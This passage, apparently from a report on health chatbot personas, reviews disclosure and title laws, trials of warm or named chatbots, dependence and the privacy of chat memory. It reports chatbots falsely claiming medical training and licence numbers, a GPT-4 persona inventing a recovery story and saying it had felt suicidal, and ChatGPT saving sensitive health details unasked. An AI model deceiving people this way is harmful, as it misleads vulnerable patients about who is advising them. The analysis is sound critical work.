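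The petition alleges that Emilie then claimed to have studied medicine at Imperial College London and to hold a Pennsylvania licence, and gave an invalid licence number. Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April 2026. The law firm Dechert notes that a user created Emilie, but the state is suing the platform's owner, Character Technologies, for the unlawful practice of medicine. The state government said it was also seeking a preliminary injunction. These are the state's allegations, not a court's findings.

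Emilie may not be unusual. *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose* (White, 2026) reports that the news organisation Spotlight PA tested 10 popular companion and role-playing chatbots, and characters on five of the sites gave false Pennsylvania medical licence numbers when prompted. The reporter had chosen or created doctor characters, so the test does not measure how often ordinary users hear such claims.

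Emilie's public description, as quoted in the petition, contained no medical school or licence number, but a language model playing a doctor can invent such details. A clinic that names its chatbot "Dr. Anna" therefore needs to test how it responds when a patient asks where it trained, even if the chatbot's instructions contain no false qualifications. An "AI" banner at the top of the page would not prevent the chatbot from contradicting it further down.

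### What the rules mean for "Dr. Anna" and "Nurse Anna"

The European Union's AI Act requires providers to design chatbots so that people learn they are interacting with an AI, unless this is obvious to a reasonably well-informed and observant person (European Commission, *Article 50*). The information must be clear and come no later than the first interaction. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026, and the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* lists maximum fines of 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover.

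A "provider" is an organisation that develops a system, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. A clinic that commissions Anna and offers it under its own brand can therefore be both a provider and a deployer.

The European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how to apply the duty. The Commission approved their content in July 2026 but left formal adoption until the translations were ready. Under the guidelines, calling a chatbot an "assistant" is not enough to disclose that it is an AI, and a human profile picture makes this less obvious. One prominent notice is usually enough, but periodic reminders are likely to be necessary in some contexts, including health advice. The chatbot must also disclose that it is an AI whenever someone asks.

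Article 50 doesn't prohibit the title "Dr." or "Nurse". A persona introduced as "Dr. Anna, an AI system" could satisfy the duty to disclose. It could still break other laws. According to the guidelines, EU consumer law prohibits misleading people about the main characteristics of a service.

The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 489* (2025) extends existing bans on the false use of professional titles to companies that develop or deploy AI. The governor approved it in October 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the California Board of Psychology's *Legislative Advisory*. An analysis by the California Board of Behavioral Sciences (2025), written in May 2025 before the bill passed, lists a further ban on any wording that implies a licensed human is giving the care or advice. Orrick's law firm summary, *California Enacts New Restrictions on Deceptive Use of Healthcare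 Licensing Terms* (2025), confirms that the final law covers both advertising and how the system functions, and that each use of a prohibited term is a separate violation. Licensing boards can seek injunctions.

"Dr. Anna" is therefore a clear risk in California, and so is "Nurse Anna", because nursing is a licensed profession. *The AI Doctor Is Out*, an interpretation by another law firm, Epstein Becker Green, gives "I'm Dr. Smith" as an example of an overt misrepresentation and suggests that even conversational tone could count. "Anna, your AI nurse" is a harder case because it makes clear that Anna is an AI but still uses a title that suggests a licence.

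Illinois restricts the service as well as its name. *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026) lists it with Colorado, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont. If Anna provides therapy, dropping the title or adding an AI label would not get around such a ban. The statute's definition of therapy determines whether the ban covers a service that only answers questions about medicines.

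| Rule | What it controls | Consequence for "Dr. Anna" or "Nurse Anna" |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50(1) | Whether people know it is an AI | Needs a clear AI notice, and probably reminders |
| California, AB 489 | Words that imply a health licence | The title is likely to be unlawful |
| Illinois, AI therapy law | Whether a chatbot may provide therapy | Changing the title does not make AI therapy lawful |

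The European Commission says one purpose of its disclosure rule is to help people avoid relying too much on AI systems and "calibrate their trust in the content". The HeartBot result suggests that disclosure can inform some users, since a sizeable minority may not realise that they are talking to a machine, even one with "bot" in its name. But the claim that disclosure calibrates trust lacks support, since no experiment here found that an AI label made people better at judging whether advice is correct.

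Honesty is a stronger reason for disclosure. In the experiment by Ballot and colleagues, the false human label was more persuasive, which could tempt a company to use one. Article 50 removes that option, so some accurate advice may persuade fewer people. The debates under the AI label still reduced belief in conspiracy theories.

Reminders may be less useful than the guidelines imply. The Commission itself warns that people get used to banners and stop seeing them, and more than half of the participants in the German disclaimer experiment failed the question about what the disclaimer said. A reminder given when a patient asks "Are you a real nurse?" should be harder to overlook than a banner the patient has already seen several times.

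Rules about titles apply whether or not patients notice an AI label. California's law prohibits the misleading term itself, and the Pennsylvania statute behind the Emilie case doesn't require the state to show that anyone was individually injured. A regulator could therefore act against "Nurse Anna" even if the title had no measurable effect on trust.

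## Do personas keep people engaged, and does that improve their health?

A deployer might accept some misplaced trust in Anna if the persona also made patients healthier. The usual argument is that the persona creates a bond, the bond keeps people using the service, they disclose more as they return, and better-informed help improves their health. Most of the experiments described so far measured earlier steps in this chain but not health itself. Lee followed what students disclosed over three weeks, and Langevin and colleagues asked whether women intended to book a mammogram, but not whether they went.

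Effects can shrink along such a chain even if every link is real. Suppose that a persona strengthens the bond by 0.5 standard deviations. Each standard deviation of bond then adds 0.3 of use, each of use adds 0.3 of disclosure, and each of disclosure improves health by 0.2. With these invented figures, the persona's effect on health is:

0.5 × 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.009 standard deviations

A trial would need nearly 200,000 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect that small. A persona could have a larger effect by acting more directly, for example by getting people to finish exercises that work even if they disclose little.

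The evidence that bonds keep people using a service is mostly correlational, because researchers can't randomly assign who forms a bond the way they can assign a persona or a topic that leads people to disclose more.

### What a high alliance score means

Studies of therapy chatbots usually measure the user's bond with the chatbot on a working alliance scale. In psychotherapy, the working alliance consists of an emotional bond between patient and therapist and their agreement on the goals of treatment and the tasks that should achieve them. Patients with a stronger alliance tend to do better in face-to-face therapy. Researchers have adapted the questionnaires for chatbots, often by replacing "therapist" with the chatbot's name, but *The Digital Therapeutic Alliance With Mental Health Chatbots* notes that they haven't settled what an alliance with a chatbot means.

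Users tend to rate named chatbots highly. In *The efficacy, feasibility, and technical outcomes of a GPT-4o-based chatbot Amanda*, people who used Amanda for relationship support rated their alliance with it 4.75 out of 6. We can't tell whether the persona caused this score, because nobody rated the same program without a name. People may give high ratings because the advice helped, they had wanted to talk to someone, or they rate most things generously. Amanda's users also found it somewhat robotic and only moderately humanlike, so a high score may not require a convincing character.

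Some trials have a comparison group, but not one that isolates the effect of the persona. *Clinical Efficacy, Therapeutic Mechanisms, and Implementation Features of Cognitive Behavioral Therapy–Based Chatbots* reports that users of the therapy chatbot XiaoE gave higher alliance scores than people who received an e-book, but a chatbot differs from a book in many ways besides having a name. A fair test would give both groups the same exercises and replies, remove the persona from one version, and use the same neutral wording, such as "the programme", in both questionnaires.

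The wording of the questions matters because naming a character encourages people to think of one. *Association between working alliance and treatment outcomes in a mobile health intervention* (Schläpfer, Barth and colleagues, 2026) examined CanRelax, an app in which a scripted chatbot called Lumy coaches adults with cancer in relaxation and mindfulness. Questions about the bond referred to Lumy, while those about tasks and goals referred to the app. The bond scored highest, at 4.04 out of 5, compared with 3.46 for goals and 2.79 for tasks.

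Yet when Schläpfer and colleagues compared 117 people's alliance in week 4 with their distress in week 10, the bond had the weakest correlation. After adjusting for initial distress, age, sex and expectations, the correlation was −0.10 for the bond (95% confidence interval −0.27 to 0.09), −0.20 for tasks and −0.19 for goals. These estimates are too imprecise to show that the bond matters less, especially since many people gave it nearly the maximum score. Still, they give a deployer little reason to treat a strong bond as a sign of recovery. Even a clear correlation could arise because people warm to an app that has already helped them.

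### Does a bond keep people coming back?

*Exploring Real-World Use of AI Chatbots for Mental Health Support*, a survey, found that people with a stronger working alliance with a chatbot used chatbots more often, but not for longer at a time. The bond may bring people back, or people who already find a chatbot useful may both return to it and feel attached to it.

A chatbot can also get high average ratings when people use it very little. Schäfer, Krause and Köhler (2026), in *Engagement, Feasibility, and Perceived Alliance With a Large Language Model–Enabled Mental Health*, followed people who had signed up for Clare, a chatbot that offers psychological support by phone and text. Early on, users rated their alliance with Clare 3.76 out of 5 on average, above the researchers' threshold of 3.45 for a high score. But of 348 active users, only 53 met the criteria for the four-week analysis and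 21 for the eight-week analysis. Some of the others may have kept using Clare without completing the questionnaires, but average calls and messages peaked in the first week and then declined.

The 53 people who remained reported less distress after four weeks. Schäfer and colleagues do not attribute any of the change to Clare, because the study had no control group and those who stayed were a small, selected minority. If alliance scores rise over time in such a study, one reason may be that people who feel no bond have left.

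### A persona that claims to have recovered

*Collective Voice* (Choi, Yoo and colleagues, 2025) compared two personas in one service for people with eating disorders. In some treatment programmes, people who have recovered mentor those who are still ill. Such mentors are scarce, and the work can revive their own symptoms. The researchers therefore instructed GPT-4 to play RecoveryTeller, a mentor who had recovered from an eating disorder. RecoveryTeller told a short story about its past, then made a suggestion based on that story. WellnessBot, a mentor with no such past, gave similar suggestions without the story.

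The researchers gave both chatbots 73 posts from an online forum to check that their help was comparable. The replies contained similar amounts of emotional and practical support. However, 68 of RecoveryTeller's replies described personal experience, compared with at most one of WellnessBot's. Twenty-six women with eating disorders then used each chatbot for ten days, in random order, and compared them.

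| Which chatbot was higher for... | RecoveryTeller | WellnessBot | No difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bond | 18 | 2 | 6 |
| Emotional support | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Willingness to communicate | 13 | 10 | 3 |
| Informational support | 6 | 11 | 9 |
| Trust | 7 | 5 | 14 |
| Overall preference | 9 | 13 | 4 |

Only the difference in bond is hard to attribute to chance, and it didn't lead to more use. The women averaged 3.9 exchanges a day with RecoveryTeller and 5.0 with WellnessBot, and their messages to RecoveryTeller were slightly shorter. A few very busy days inflate the WellnessBot average, but its median was also higher (3 against 2). However, use of WellnessBot declined significantly over time for 12 women, compared with 6 for RecoveryTeller. A life story might therefore help hold people's interest over a longer period, but a ten-day trial is too short to test this.

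The researchers had told everyone that RecoveryTeller's past was simulated, but many of the women still believed that its stories drew on the experiences of real people who had recovered. Choi and colleagues call this impression "embedded authenticity". One woman told the chatbot that its advice felt more genuine "because your advice comes from your experience". A language model has probably learned from some real accounts of recovery, but nobody had selected or checked any for RecoveryTeller, so part of the women's trust rested on a source that the researchers had not provided.

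The same claim could also reduce trust. One woman asked for details, got vague answers and concluded that the chatbot might not really understand. Another trusted it less because it kept saying that it had been through exactly the same things. Some vagueness was deliberate, since the instructions ruled out weights and other numbers that might trigger symptoms. Adding those details could make the stories more convincing but also more dangerous to people with symptoms.

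Several women found hope in RecoveryTeller, a character presented as having recovered, but one said that hearing about its recovery made her feel deprived because she was still ill. Another participant wrote that she often felt like dying and asked whether RecoveryTeller had ever felt that way, and it replied that it had. An invented past is hardest to justify in an exchange like this, when the user may rely on it most.

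### Does confiding in a chatbot help?

Ho, Hancock and Miner (2018) tested whether disclosure makes people feel better and whether it matters who seems to be listening. They randomly assigned participants to discuss either their feelings about a concern or their schedule for the day. They told some that their partner was a person and others that it was a chatbot, though a person wrote all the replies.

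Public Health Post's *Chatbot Chats to Improve Health*, written by the first author, reports that people who discussed their feelings felt better, more optimistic and more understood than those who discussed their schedule. People benefited equally and disclosed just as much whether they were told their partner was a chatbot or a person. *Digital Confessions*, a later experiment with 286 people, also compared human and chatbot partners and found no difference in how intimate people considered their own disclosures.

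Ho and colleagues assigned the topic at random, so the improvement can't simply reflect happier people choosing to confide more. But they measured how people felt straight after one conversation, not whether an illness improved. They also compared talking about feelings with not talking about them, which is a much bigger difference than a persona makes by getting a patient to add two sentences to an answer.

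The result also depends on good replies. Ho and colleagues used human partners because chatbots at the time responded poorly to emotional disclosure. Current language models respond far better, but the experiment shows only that the chatbot label did no harm when a person was replying.

How a chatbot responds may matter more than whether it has a backstory. In *Emotional Support from AI Chatbots*, Meng and Dai (2021) found that emotional support helped more when the conversation partner also shared something personal. But a chatbot that talked about itself without offering support reduced stress less than one that did not respond to the person's stress at all. So if Anna answers a worried patient only with a story about her own depression, she might help less than if she had not responded to the worry.

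### Does the agent add anything to the therapy?

*Impact of Conversational and Animation Features of a Mental Health App* (Six, Schlesener and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a more humanlike agent makes therapy content work better. For two weeks, 209 college students used AirHeart, an app that teaches brief cognitive behavioural therapy. Each student chose the face, body and clothes of a "virtual coach". The researchers randomly assigned whether the coach moved and gestured or stood still with a blank expression, and whether it asked questions that students could answer aloud or allowed no reply.

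| Symptom score, all versions combined | Before | After two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| Depression (0–24) | 6.35 | 5.50 |
| Stress (0–40) | 17.02 | 15.91 |
| Rumination (0–88) | 41.92 | 40.42 |

Neither animation nor conversation significantly affected any of these changes. Six and colleagues conclude that the app reduced symptoms whichever features the coach had, and suggest that its humanlike presence alone may have been enough. The trial can't support either claim because every student had a coach and the same therapy content, with no comparison group that went without the coach or the app. Scores could have fallen because exams ended or because people answer differently the second time. The analysis also left out students who completed fewer than two therapy modules.

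The trial also doesn't rule out a benefit from the features. Judging from the published test of the fall in depression, it could reliably detect only a difference of about 1.5 points between the animated and still versions. The average fall was 0.85 points, so the trial would probably have missed a feature that doubled the benefit. Conversation was also at a disadvantage, since 102 of the 170 students who commented on possible improvements mentioned a robotic voice or interaction, and some complained that the coach's replies ignored what they had said.

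Animation did have a large effect on usability ratings. Students with the moving coach rated the app's ease of use at 39.9, compared with 23.4 among those with the still one. They also rated it as better organised (31.0 against 17.3) and more useful (32.2 against 22.2). These gaps are between one and two standard deviations. Some of the difference may be because a voice coming from a motionless, blank-faced figure is odd, and a plain screen might have been rated higher than the still coach.

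Users much preferred the animated version, but that preference did not come with a detectable improvement in health. The trial also does not show whether the preference would keep people using the app, because the researchers asked everyone to use it every other day and gave them course credit or a gift card for taking part.

### Four weeks with a warm or cold chatbot

A much larger trial examined more of the links between persona, engagement and health. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 UK adults talk to a language model for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers changed the model's manner by adding or subtracting a pattern of numbers in its internal calculations, which let them set the strength of the change precisely. The versions ranged from a cold, formal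 model to one that joked, expressed emotions, claimed to have had life experiences and sought a relationship with the user.

| Outcome | Warm versions minus cold versions |
|---|---|
| Engaging (0–100) | +7.4 |
| Helpful (0–100) | +0.2, not significant |
| Comfort with sharing personal information (0–100) | +2.5 |
| Reliance (0–100) | +2.7 |
| Sadness when conversations ended (0–100) | +6.0 |
| Wish for AI companionship in future (0–100) | +5.8 |
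| Emotional health (standard deviations) | 0.00, not significant |
| Social health (standard deviations) | +0.04, not significant |

Warmth strengthened attachment and made people slightly more comfortable disclosing, but did not improve their emotional health. The estimate of the effect on emotional health is fairly precise, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.05 to 0.05 standard deviations. Disclosure was measured by a rating of comfort, so people may not have revealed more.

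The topic again had more influence than the persona. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned people to discuss either personal, emotional subjects or UK politics. The emotional topics raised comfort with sharing by 6.7 points and reliance by 8.6, but this group ended the month with slightly worse emotional health (0.06 standard deviations) than the politics group.

The warm versions were also 11 points more engaging than the cold ones in the first session, but only 4 points more by the twentieth. A clinic that chose Anna's manner after a single round of user testing could therefore overestimate how much patients would like her a month later. People found the moderately warm version more engaging than the warmest.

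The participants were members of the public talking to a general-purpose model, so a warm persona might still help patients complete a treatment that works. Because participants were paid for sessions on a fixed schedule, the trial can't show whether warmth brings people back when nobody asks them to return. The main comparison was between warm and cold versions, with the unaltered model between them, so it may overstate what a deployer would gain or lose by adding warmth to an ordinary chatbot.

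### Loneliness and dependence

The attachment that Kirk and colleagues found may be harmful. They looked for people who grew sadder about ending conversations while liking the chatbot less, which they regard as a sign of dependency. About one more person showed this pattern for every 23 given a warm version of the chatbot instead of a cold one. This is an early sign in a general sample and does not amount to a diagnosis of addiction.

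In a trial of similar length, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab had 981 adults use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*). The researchers randomly assigned each person to text, a neutral voice with a professional manner, or an engaging voice that was more expressive and responsive. They also varied whether people discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked.

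People used the chatbot for an average of 4.4 minutes a day with text, 5.6 with the neutral voice and 6.2 with the engaging one. At the same amount of daily use, both voice groups ended the month slightly less lonely and less emotionally dependent on the chatbot than the text group. These advantages faded with longer daily use. Among heavy users, the neutral voice was associated with less socialising and more problematic use than text, so a professional manner is not necessarily safer.

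Adjusting for daily use may hide part of any harm from voice, because voice led people to spend more time with the chatbot, and people who spent more time were more dependent on it. A deployer would learn more from the unadjusted difference between the randomised groups.

Across all versions, people who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, socialised less and depended on it more, even after adjustment for their starting levels. The researchers did not assign anyone to heavy use, so people may have talked to the chatbot more because they were becoming lonelier. The trial also had no group without a chatbot, so the small average fall in loneliness could have come from holidays or the season.

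In the trial, participants disclosed more about themselves in text than with either voice, and more with the engaging voice than the neutral one, as scored by a language model. Fang and colleagues suggest that typing feels more private. But the chatbot also disclosed more about itself and showed more empathy in text, so voice alone may not explain the difference.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 adults to spend at least 10 minutes a day for 21 days either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. Replika had no significant overall effect on social health or relationships. People who saw it as more humanlike reported that it had affected their social lives more, but the researchers did not randomly assign how humanlike it seemed. People who wanted company more at the start also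 tended to see Replika as more humanlike.

Average effects near zero could still hide serious harm to a few people. *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) examined people who had experienced harm in relationships with companion chatbots, including one who turned to a character called "Psychologist" for emotional support and practical advice. People who depended on a chatbot also tended to see it as a genuine companion, trust it and tell it vulnerable details of their private lives. Because the researchers chose people who had been harmed, the study can't show how common such harm is. A clinic would normally count trust, frequent use and disclosure as signs that its persona was working, but a patient who has begun to depend on the persona can show all of them too.

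## Do users know who can see what they tell the persona?

Suppose a patient tells a chatbot named Anna, "I have about twenty drinks a week, but I told my doctor six." A nurse would have a professional duty to keep this confidential, and the patient may expect the same of a chatbot that is called a nurse. Anna looks the same whether a clinic or an app company runs it, but the legal protection for what the patient typed can be very different.

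Jennifer Oliva explains in a 2026 Techdirt article that the main US health privacy law, the Health Insurance Portability and Accountability Act (HIPAA), binds hospitals, doctors, insurers and the companies that work for them. It does not cover what people enter into a period-tracking app or a search engine. HIPAA would therefore normally cover a persona such as Anna if a clinic ran it, but not if a consumer app did. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) adds that chatbot companies' terms let the companies share conversations and train models on them, and that courts can subpoena the logs.

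Medical confidentiality has limits too. Oliva notes that providers can share, sell or hand over even HIPAA-covered records in ways that may surprise patients. But a nurse's employer at least has to follow rules about when it may do so.

Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns*, interviewed 21 US adults who used general-purpose chatbots for mental health support. Seven believed that HIPAA or similar rules protected their conversations. One had always signed confidentiality papers with therapists and assumed that clicking "agree" on ChatGPT had the same effect. Seventeen had only a vague idea of how the company stored or used what they wrote, and 13 had never read a privacy policy.

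Ten of the 21 participants did take precautions, such as leaving out names. One asked the chatbot for a story about a 65-year-old woman in a book and discussed her own problems through the character. The sample is too small to show how common any of this is. The researchers also did not compare personas, so we don't know whether a title such as "nurse" makes the mistaken belief more likely.

### Where the sentence can go

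The company first stores the sentence about drinking in its chat log. The service may then save a short note, such as "User has about 20 drinks a week", in a memory that it uses in later conversations. If the patient asks about poor sleep months later, the chatbot might bring up alcohol.

The company may also hold the note alongside other data. In July 2026 OpenAI made ChatGPT Health, which lets users connect their medical records, broadly available in the United States. According to *If AI Reads Your Medical Record, It Should Show Its Work* (Austria, 2026), ChatGPT Health can offer health suggestions without a new question from the patient. If the patient's record lists six drinks a week, the company may now hold both that figure and the one in the note.

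Courts can make a log public as well. Lee (2026), in *Your ChatGPT Conversations Are Not Private*, describes a December 2026 ruling by a US federal judge that OpenAI could not keep secret the ChatGPT conversations of a person who had carried out a school shooting in Canada. OpenAI had argued, among other things, that US law restricts the disclosure of electronic communications. The case is weak evidence of the risk to an ordinary patient, because it involved a school shooting over which victims' families were suing OpenAI. But it shows that a company's objection may not be enough to keep a log sealed.

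### What ChatGPT saved

*Vulnerabilities in Personalization* (Zaman and Hoque, September 2026) compared what people told ChatGPT with what it saved in memory, using 179,057 conversations donated by 1,057 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. A language model read the users' messages, sorted each health-related conversation into one of seven categories by its most sensitive detail, and scored the privacy risk from 1 (none) to 5 (extreme). Stigmatised conditions, including substance use, were meant to score 5, so the sentence about drinking probably would too.

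About 21% of the conversations contained personal health information, and 3.6% scored 4 or 5. The researchers then applied the same method to 7,051 memory entries from 766 of the users.

| Most sensitive detail | Share of health-related chats | Share of health-related memory entries |
|---|---|---|
| Age, gender or occupation | 40% | 62% |
| Diet, exercise, sleep or supplements | 25% | 17% |
| Symptoms or physical state | 16% | 4% |
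| Name of a hospital, clinic or doctor | 9% | 6% |
| Stigmatised condition | 8% | 5% |
| Patient number or similar identifier | 2% | 2% |
| Living conditions | 1% | 3% |

In the table, symptoms and stigmatised conditions made up a smaller share of the health details in memory than in the chats. There were about 3,100 chats about stigmatised conditions and only 135 such memory entries. Most sentences like the one about drinking probably stayed in the log and were not saved to memory. Zaman and Hoque argue that memory selectively turns passing symptoms into permanent diagnostic traits. The table does not suggest that this is the usual pattern, though it can happen. One entry, which they altered to protect the user, recorded treatment for opioid addiction.

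The researchers also found health information in 41% of the memory entries, almost twice the rate in the chats. However, the model gave 82% of the entries the lowest risk score, which was meant for text without personal health information. These figures can't both be right, because the risk scores imply that only 18% of the entries contained health information, slightly less than in the chats. The model may have classified details such as a user's age or job as health information even when they were unrelated to a medical question.

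The evidence that ChatGPT saved things unasked is stronger. In 95% of cases, the researchers found no request such as "remember this" in the user's preceding message. They searched for a list of phrases in four languages and allowed for misspellings. They would have missed requests phrased differently, but probably not enough to change the overall finding.

They present this as contradicting OpenAI's promise that users control the memory. It does so only partly, because a help page reproduced in their appendix said that ChatGPT might save details without being asked. The page also said that ChatGPT was trained not to save sensitive information on its own initiative. The 135 entries about stigmatised conditions are hard to reconcile with that claim, unless users had asked ChatGPT to save most of them.

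The donors came from a crowdwork site, knew how to export their data and were willing to hand over their whole history, so people with more to hide may have stayed away. More than three-quarters were under 35, and only nine were 55 or older. Software had removed names and locations before the analysis, which probably hid some identifying details. But the model had instructions to assume that anyone who mentioned a symptom or a drug was talking about themselves, which would inflate the count.

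The study also covers an older version of ChatGPT's memory. By September 2026, OpenAI had made a summary the default, and users saw individual entries only if they switched back. Because all the participants used ordinary ChatGPT, the results can't show whether they would have disclosed more to a character like Anna.

### When a chatbot seems to understand

Interviews suggest that a persona's manner might affect users' privacy. For *How Does Perceived Empathy From AI Chatbots Shape Users' Privacy Attitudes* (October 2026), Cao, Laabadli and colleagues interviewed 21 US adults who had at some point felt that a chatbot showed empathy. The recruitment material did not mention privacy. "Almost all" participants (the paper's term for 16 to 20 people) said they shared more when a chatbot seemed empathetic, and "most" (12 to 15) did nothing to protect their privacy in such conversations.

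A few people, at most five, expected an empathetic chatbot to protect their data better. One reasoned that the makers of a chatbot for emotional support would prioritize security. This is trust in the company rather than in the chatbot's advice, and it may be misplaced.

Most participants believed that the chatbot could not share their feelings or care about them, but they still valued its detailed understanding and lack of judgement. Telling users that Anna is an AI may therefore do little to make them more cautious. When a chatbot remembered what participants had said before, they also took this as a sign of understanding. The memory that stores the sentence about drinking may therefore encourage users to disclose more.

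The interviews cannot show that empathy caused people to share more. Someone who writes about a parent's death will usually get a sympathetic reply, so the disclosure may produce the empathy. People may also misjudge what makes them open up. A few of the people Cao and colleagues interviewed used only text because they thought they disclosed more when speaking. In the month-long trial by Fang and colleagues, however, people disclosed more in text.

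### Do humanlike cues raise or lower privacy concern?

Experiments on this question have had conflicting results. Ischen and colleagues found fewer privacy concerns with a more humanlike chatbot that recommended products. According to Li, Luximon and Zhang's review of earlier work, Ha and colleagues found more privacy concerns with online assistants that had humanlike cues. They suggested that fear of improper disclosure outweighed the comfort of familiarity.

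The setting does not explain the difference well, because humanlike cues don't always reassure people in commercial settings or worry them in health care. The same review describes a study in which humanlike websites raised privacy concerns among consumers who had little need for interaction and felt socially excluded. In Li, Luximon and Zhang's experiment with triage videos, people who felt more social presence had lower privacy concerns (a standardised coefficient of −0.38), though this was only a correlation.

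The sensitivity of the topic may matter more. The patients in those triage videos had mild complaints, such as a blocked nose or a cough, which few people would mind others knowing about. In the experiment by Cox and colleagues, participants were more comfortable with the "stranger" that promised to forget than with the "companion" when the topic was loneliness, but not when it was hobbies. But the two differed in both relationship and memory, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of a humanlike cue.

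The type of cue could also explain some of the disagreement, since a human name suggests friendliness while other cues suggest that someone is watching. The review cites two experiments by Sohn in which the mere presence of a messaging service made people feel watched and increased their privacy concerns. A single cue may suggest both. One user of the companion chatbot told Cox and colleagues, "i think it's getting friendly but it's just harvesting some info". This user liked the chatbot less because they were suspicious of the company behind it.

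No experiment described here separates these explanations. An experiment that could separate them would vary the name, the memory and the sensitivity of the topic independently. It would also include separate questions about Anna and the company, because a persona could make people less worried about one and more worried about the other.

### Promises to forget

A promise to forget should help people who hold back because they fear a lasting record, and several users of the stranger chatbot said that it did. One felt able to be honest because "my thoughts were not collected and saved". The researchers had in fact logged those thoughts, though they did not read them. Some users of the companion kept their answers vague or left out names.

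The effect on what people wrote is uncertain. Even for the questions about loneliness, the 95% confidence interval ran from about 3 words fewer with the stranger to 30 more. The study had no neutral version, so any difference may have arisen because the promise to forget encouraged people or because the promise to remember put them off.

The chatbot's promise not to save the conversation also signalled that something sensitive was coming. One person noted that, after making this promise, it asked nothing they would consider a secret. A privacy notice before an ordinary question might therefore make the question seem more intrusive than it is.

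In a scenario study, *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement*, Kwesi, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked 354 US adults who used chatbots for emotional support how each of nine privacy controls would change their willingness to use a chatbot. People responded best to being able to delete conversations or a whole account, and almost as well to an anonymous mode. Keeping their words out of model training was much less popular, with odds of a higher rating 0.31 times those for deleting conversations. Processing on the user's own device did worst, at 0.25 times the odds for deleting conversations, although it could keep users' words from reaching the company at all.

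These ratios compare each control with deletion, so they don't show that a training opt-out puts people off compared with having no controls. But people seemed to prefer controls whose effects they could see. At least 33 were confused about on-device processing, and one thought it meant continuing the conversation on another device. The opt-out also made people aware of a use of their data that many had not considered. Participants were told only that the anonymous mode would keep a conversation out of their account history, not that the company would delete anything.

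Participants who saw a login as protection were often thinking of people who could pick up their phone, such as a "snoopy spouse", rather than remote hackers. About one in six participants (59 people) thought that no control could really protect them.

Another approach is to let people edit what they have told the chatbot. In *Disclose with Care* (Li, Xiao and Li, 2026), a chatbot interviewed 188 people about using AI in job interviews. Some could edit their answers afterwards, and some of those also got AI suggestions for removing names, dates and places. The suggestions reduced identifying details without making the answers significantly less relevant or clear. Editing without suggestions sometimes led people to reveal more. People who got the suggestions did not feel more in control than the others, so asking only about their feelings would not have revealed the benefit.

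For a patient, this could mean removing an employer's name but keeping the number of drinks. Removing the name protects the patient only if the deployer also discards the original. The researchers kept both versions for their analysis.

### What to say before the first sensitive question

Since many users never read the privacy policy, a notice about who can see their answers belongs in the conversation, just before Anna asks about alcohol. A clinic might write: "Anna is software run by this clinic. Your care team can read your answers, and we add them to your medical record. Our supplier keeps a copy for 30 days and may not train its models on it. A court could order us to hand over your answers." An app company would need a different notice: "We are not a clinic, and medical confidentiality law does not cover this chat. We keep it until you delete it. Anna will use what you say in later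 chats unless you turn memory off."

Each statement must match what the service does, so the company's notice should also cover training, sharing, court orders, and whether deleting a chat also deletes the memory and backups. Both services should let people skip the question and still get general advice, and warn them if the chat stays visible on a shared phone.

None of these experiments measured what people disclosed after seeing an accurate notice of this kind. Some patients would probably say less, but they could ask a doctor or an anonymous helpline instead. Patients who still mentioned the twenty drinks would at least know who might read about them.

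## What should a deployer measure?

Suppose a clinic is building a chatbot that asks new patients about their drinking and medicines and answers their questions. The clinic could leave it unnamed or call it "Maya". It could also present the chatbot as a nurse or have a voice read the messages aloud. Published experiments suggest what might go wrong with each choice, but most used a single session or an imagined conversation, so the clinic has to find out how its own patients respond.

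*Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions* (2025), which the UK government wrote for public services, advises evaluators to consider experiments first and rule out those that aren't feasible or appropriate. Personas suit experiments because software can show different patients different versions at almost no cost. The plan for Maya applies this advice, but it is a proposal. Nobody has run this trial, and the thresholds are examples.

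### Separating the name, the title and the voice

A factorial design tests every combination of the choices. With a name, a title and a voice, that makes eight versions.

| Label above every message | Text only | Text, also read aloud |
|---|---|---|
| "AI assistant" | Version 1 (control) | Version 2 |
| "Maya, AI assistant" | Version 3 | Version 4 |
| "AI nurse" | Version 5 | Version 6 |
| "Maya, AI nurse" | Version 7 | Version 8 |

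The software assigns people to versions at random. To find the effect of the name, the clinic compares everyone who saw "Maya" with everyone who didn't. Both groups contain the same mix of titles and voices, so only the name differs. The clinic can regroup the same people by title or by voice to find the effects of those cues. Comparing only version 1 with version 8 would measure the combined effect of the cues, not the effect of each one.

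The replies must be identical in every version, including how often the chatbot uses the word "I". The control version in the mammogram experiment by Langevin and colleagues didn't meet this condition. The FDA's *Executive Summary for the Digital Health Advisory Committee Meeting* (2025), a discussion document from the US regulator of medical devices, describes a similar principle for trials of digital mental health products. Under that principle, the control should match the tested product in everything except the element under test.

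For the same reason, everyone should type their answers, even in the spoken versions. Earlier research gives little idea of what effect a voice would have. Abramson and colleagues found only two health care studies that compared text with speech and visible characters. The studies averaged 18 participants, and people in both preferred text.

The clinic should test the nurse title separately because it could mislead real patients and is likely to be unlawful in California. After taking legal advice, the clinic could test the title on volunteers with fictional health problems and leave it out of the trial with patients. That trial would then have four versions: name and voice, name only, voice only, and neither.

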